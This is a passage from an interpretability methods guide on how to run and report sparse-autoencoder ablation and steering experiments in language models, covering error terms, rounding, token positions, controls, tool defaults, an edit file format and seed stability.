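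| Repeat with random latents, matched for edit size | A smaller effect | An effect that any edit of this size would have |

### Setting a latent to its own value

If an edit sets a latent's activation z to its existing value and keeps the error term e, then h′ = h and the output should stay the same. A clear change in the output usually means the code dropped e or restored it from another run.

Rounding can still cause small differences. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 3 12B on pairs of prompts that began with the same text. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so the activations at the last shared token should have been identical. The median difference was 0.28% of their length and the largest was 0.90%, which is consistent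 with bfloat16 rounding. The SAEs had much larger reconstruction errors, about 14% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen, so a missing error term would be easy to distinguish from rounding.

Rounding can also erase a small edit. Near 1,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so adding 1 to a coordinate of 1,000 leaves it at 1,000. Running the model in 32-bit precision avoids this.

Passing this check proves little by itself. An edit that never runs passes, and so does one that uses an SAE for the wrong layer, because adding e cancels any reconstruction error. Code that computes h + (v − z)d directly passes trivially, since setting v = z adds exactly zero.

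### Does the SAE match the model?

A researcher can check for a mismatched SAE by running it on ordinary text without the BOS token and comparing the variance explained and the number of active latents with the developers' figures.

The way a library loads the language model can cause a mismatch between the model's activations and those the SAE was trained on. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the documentation for an open-source SAE library, warns that the default loading function of TransformerLens, which SAELens builds on, processes the model's weights in a way that may break the SAE. This processing is meant to preserve the model's predictions, so the unedited model looks fine despite the mismatch. The guide recommends a loading function that skips this step.

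A poor reconstruction can have other causes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the same 34% error in Qwen3-8B with and without chat formatting, and they attribute it to the SAE's limit of 100 active latents per token. But Qwen's developers trained that SAE on the base model, whereas the study used the chat model. Changing the text format doesn't test whether this mismatch contributes to the error, but running the SAE on the base model would.

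### Finding the edited tokens

The next step is to record h′ − h at every token, alongside the token's text. For a zero ablation, this difference should be −zd where the latent is active and zero elsewhere. The record shows whether the code also edits BOS, applies the edit twice or stops applying it when generation begins.

Cached generation needs a further test. If an edit is meant to apply at every token, a researcher can generate 20 tokens with the edited model and the cache on, then process the prompt and those tokens in a single pass with the same edit. The two runs should give the same next-token probabilities, up to rounding, because the single pass recomputes what the cache stored. If the probabilities diverge after the first generated token, the cached run has probably edited only the prompt.

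Printing the tokens also shows whether the target position has shifted. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared the tokens in 60 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair ended with a list of answer options and the other did not. In Qwen3-8B, the question mark before the options merged with the following line breaks into one token, but it was a separate token when the prompt ended there. An edit at "the question mark" would therefore act on a different token in each version.

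### Edit size and random latents

An average over all tokens can make an edit look tiny. Zeroing the latent in the ten-token prompt changes h by 20% of its length at token 4, but by only 2% on average across the prompt. It is more useful to report the number of edited tokens and the median and maximum change in h at those tokens, as a fraction of h's length.

Random latents are a fair control only if zeroing them also changes something. Most latents in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, so almost any active latent would look special compared with a random draw. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing latents across question formats, so they restricted the random pool to latents whose average activation was between half the lowest and twice the highest among the latents they studied. Ablations need a stricter control, with random latents matched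 on the length of the edit vector over the same prompts.

Comparing the chosen latent with one randomly drawn latent isn't enough either. The probability that the chosen latent has a larger effect than all of 20 matched latents by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With 99 matched latents, it is 1%.

### A null result in a clinical study

Fraile Navarro and colleagues studied why the format of a question changes a model's medical advice. They gave models descriptions of 60 patients and asked how soon each needed care. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it had to choose one of four letters, and in 71.7% when it could answer freely.

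At layer 29 of the model's 34, they looked for latents aligned with the difference in activations between the two formats. The top three were most active on the text of the answer options. They then subtracted these latents' contributions from h on every multiple-choice prompt, which leaves the error term in place. As a control, they did the same with three random latents of similar magnitude. They also confirmed that the code ran on every forward pass, and recorded how much it removed from activations about 60,000 long:

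| | Length removed | Share of h |
|---|---|---|
| Average token | 264 | 0.4% |
| Most affected token | 6,795 | 11% |

Neither this ablation nor a separate steering test changed more than two of the 60 answers.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the edit was too small to change the model's choice of letter. On average, it was only slightly larger than the rounding differences in the 12B model. Without the recorded lengths, a reader might take this result as good evidence that the latents don't matter.

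An edit that is small relative to h can still be strong, because much of an activation's length can lie in directions that all tokens share. The average difference between the two formats was itself only about 1,012 long, or 1.7% of h. The steering test subtracted this difference at every token, at up to four times its natural length. Two answers changed, both from one acceptable option to another. This makes it less likely that the ablation failed only because it was small. But the difference was an average over many tokens, so it may not capture what happens at the token where the model picks its letter.

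The random latents can show that an effect is specific to the chosen latents, but not why there was no effect. The change in the letters' logits would be more informative, because a count of changed answers misses any shift too small to change the answer.

It would also help to include an edit that should work. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to copy whole activations between matched prompts at the token that determines the answer. If this copying changes many answers, the layer is a suitable place to intervene and the three latents are probably not the main cause of the format effect. If it changes none, even a strong edit to the right latents might fail at that layer.

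### What the tools do by default

Edits with the same short description can differ between software packages. The table compares two examples from the SAELens guide with the default steering method described on Neuronpedia's *Steering* page.

| | SAELens ablation example | SAELens example for nnsight | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Set one latent to 0 | Set the 10 most active latents at each token to 0 | Add strength × vector |
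| Error term | Dropped unless the user switches it on | Dropped | Kept, since nothing replaces h |
| Positions | All, including the first | All, including the first | Special tokens only if the user ticks a box |
| Unit of strength | Raw latent activation | Raw latent activation | Raw coefficient, times a separate multiplier |

The SAELens guide covers version 6 of the library, which was first released on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. The guide's ablation example runs the model on reconstructions unless the user first sets `use_error_term` to true. The library also makes the error term separately accessible, so a researcher can remove it on its own and measure the damage.

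nnsight is a general library for reading and changing activations, so the treatment of the error term depends on the user's code. The SAELens example for it decodes the edited latents and overwrites h with the result. It also edits the first token, although an earlier example in the same guide leaves that token out when counting active latents.

Neuronpedia's steering strengths are easy to misread. An example request sets the strength to 38.5 and the multiplier to 4, which adds 154 times the vector. Under the default method, a negative strength adds a negative multiple of the direction even where the latent is inactive, although the documentation describes this as removing the feature.

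The strength setting works differently in Neuronpedia's two alternative methods. "Orthogonal Decomp" multiplies the part of h along the vector by the strength, so a strength of 1 changes nothing and 0 removes the direction. "Projection Cap" uses the strength as a limit on that part. A researcher who switches methods but keeps the same number therefore gets a different edit.

hitsainet's *Feature Steering*, the documentation for another tool, also uses raw coefficients and says they are compatible with Neuronpedia's scale. It calls strengths from 0.1 to 5 subtle and from 5 to 50 moderate. Such labels can't hold for every model, because the length of h varies so much. At layer 29 of Gemma 3 4B, where h is about 60,000 long, even 50d is less than 0.1% of that length, which is below the rounding differences measured in the 12B model.

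A steering demo hosted on Hugging Face takes a layer, a strength and a vector, and has a switch for clamping. It doesn't take an encoder, so the switch presumably clamps the projection d·h rather than the latent's activation.

Repeating one edit in a second library is a useful check on an important result, because libraries can produce different outputs even when the settings match. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes the software that now runs Neuronpedia's steering. The software uses the same names for 34 points inside a model across architectures, which makes it harder to edit the wrong place. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several incorrect outputs in the other tools.

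Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public steering demo. The company had deprecated both the demo and its SAE API by February 2026. A result from such a tool remains reproducible only if the researcher recorded the edit itself.

### A file format for edits

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* proposes a simple way to share edits, called a Steering CSV. It is a small spreadsheet with one row per latent. Each row names the SAE release, the particular SAE, the latent's index, a coefficient and an action. The available actions for editing are:

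- **add:** add the coefficient times the decoder direction
- **clamp:** where the latent is above zero, set it to the coefficient
- **clamp_cond:** do the same, but only above a stated threshold
- **clamp_refusal:** where the latent is above the threshold, set a different, refusal-related latent to the coefficient

All four editing actions apply at every position. Two other actions, for printing activations and debugging, don't edit anything by themselves. Users can add columns for comments or new settings. The paper prints the complete files, about 4 kilobytes each, for its two best unlearning edits.

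These files show the value of a precise record, because one of them seems to contradict the paper's text. The text describes Clamp Prime as using a threshold slightly above zero, but its file lists five latents with the action "clamp" and no threshold, which the format defines as a threshold of exactly zero. Among the smaller discrepancies, one column is "refusal_id" in the text but "refuse_id" in the file, so a program written from the text could fail to read the file.

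The format's "clamp" is also conditional, unlike the clamping of Templeton and colleagues, so "clamp, −300" leaves inactive latents alone.

The format has no column for the error term, the token positions, the exact language model, the numerical precision or the software version. It also doesn't specify how to combine rows. The Refusal Clamp file has ten rows that all set the same refusal latent to −500. If a program encodes h once and applies all the rows to that code, the latent ends at −500 however many rows trigger. If it writes each edit back and encodes again, a standard encoder returns at least zero for the refusal latent, so each further triggered row subtracts at least another 500d. Extra columns could record the missing settings, but the order of operations needs a rule that every program follows.

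### Would another SAE give the same result?

An edit can pass every check and still depend on one training run of the SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The study trained five SAEs from different random seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. It paired each sampled latent with one latent in each of the other four SAEs from the same setting, using a one-to-one matching that made the paired decoder directions as similar as possible overall.

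It then zeroed each latent and, separately, its partner, keeping the error term. If δ is the change in the encoder's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, a pair passes when

sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² / sum of ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

where both sums run over a set of test images. In other words, the difference between the two effects can be at most half as long as the first effect.

| Edited layer | Active latents per image token | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four partners |
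|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many latents | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when the study shuffled the partners among trained latents. Similar directions were necessary in these settings but not sufficient, since 208 of the 512 pairs with similar encoder and decoder directions failed at DINOv2's layer 6.

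A cheaper test compares only what the two latents add at the edited layer, without running the later layers. The relative error there is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activations. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so even this close match narrowly fails.

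This test wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. But it can't fully replace measuring the output. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

A failed match weakens the claim that the latent is a stable part of the model rather than a product of one training run. It doesn't mean the original edit was wrong, because subtracting zd did change the output. The study tested only image encoders, and its results varied widely even among those, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models.

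### An intervention described in full

The following paragraph describes an ablation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The latent's index and the measurements are invented. A description of a steering experiment would also need to include the strength in raw units, the latent's maximum activation and the texts used to find it, the sampling settings, and how generated tokens were treated.

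> The language model is the base version of Gemma 2 2B, in 32-bit precision and without weight processing. The SAE is `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` from the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, loaded with SAELens 6.3.0. It reads the residual stream after layer 12, counting from 0, and its decoder directions have length one. At each edited token, the code encodes the current activation h, reads the activation z of latent 4321 and replaces h with h − zd, where d is the latent's decoder direction. The other latents and the error term stay unchanged. The edit applies to every prompt token except BOS, at this layer only, and all later layers recompute. The test set is 200 prompts, none of which were used to choose the latent. Each prompt starts with BOS and runs separately, without padding. The outcome is the change in the log-probability of " Turkish" as the next token, so the model generates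 no text. The latent is active at 1.3 tokens per prompt on average. At those tokens, the edit's length relative to h has a median of 9% and a maximum of 21%. Rebuilding h from the unedited latents and the error term changes no log-probability by more than 0.0001. The controls are 99 random latents from the same SAE whose total edit length over the 200 prompts is within 10% of this latent's.
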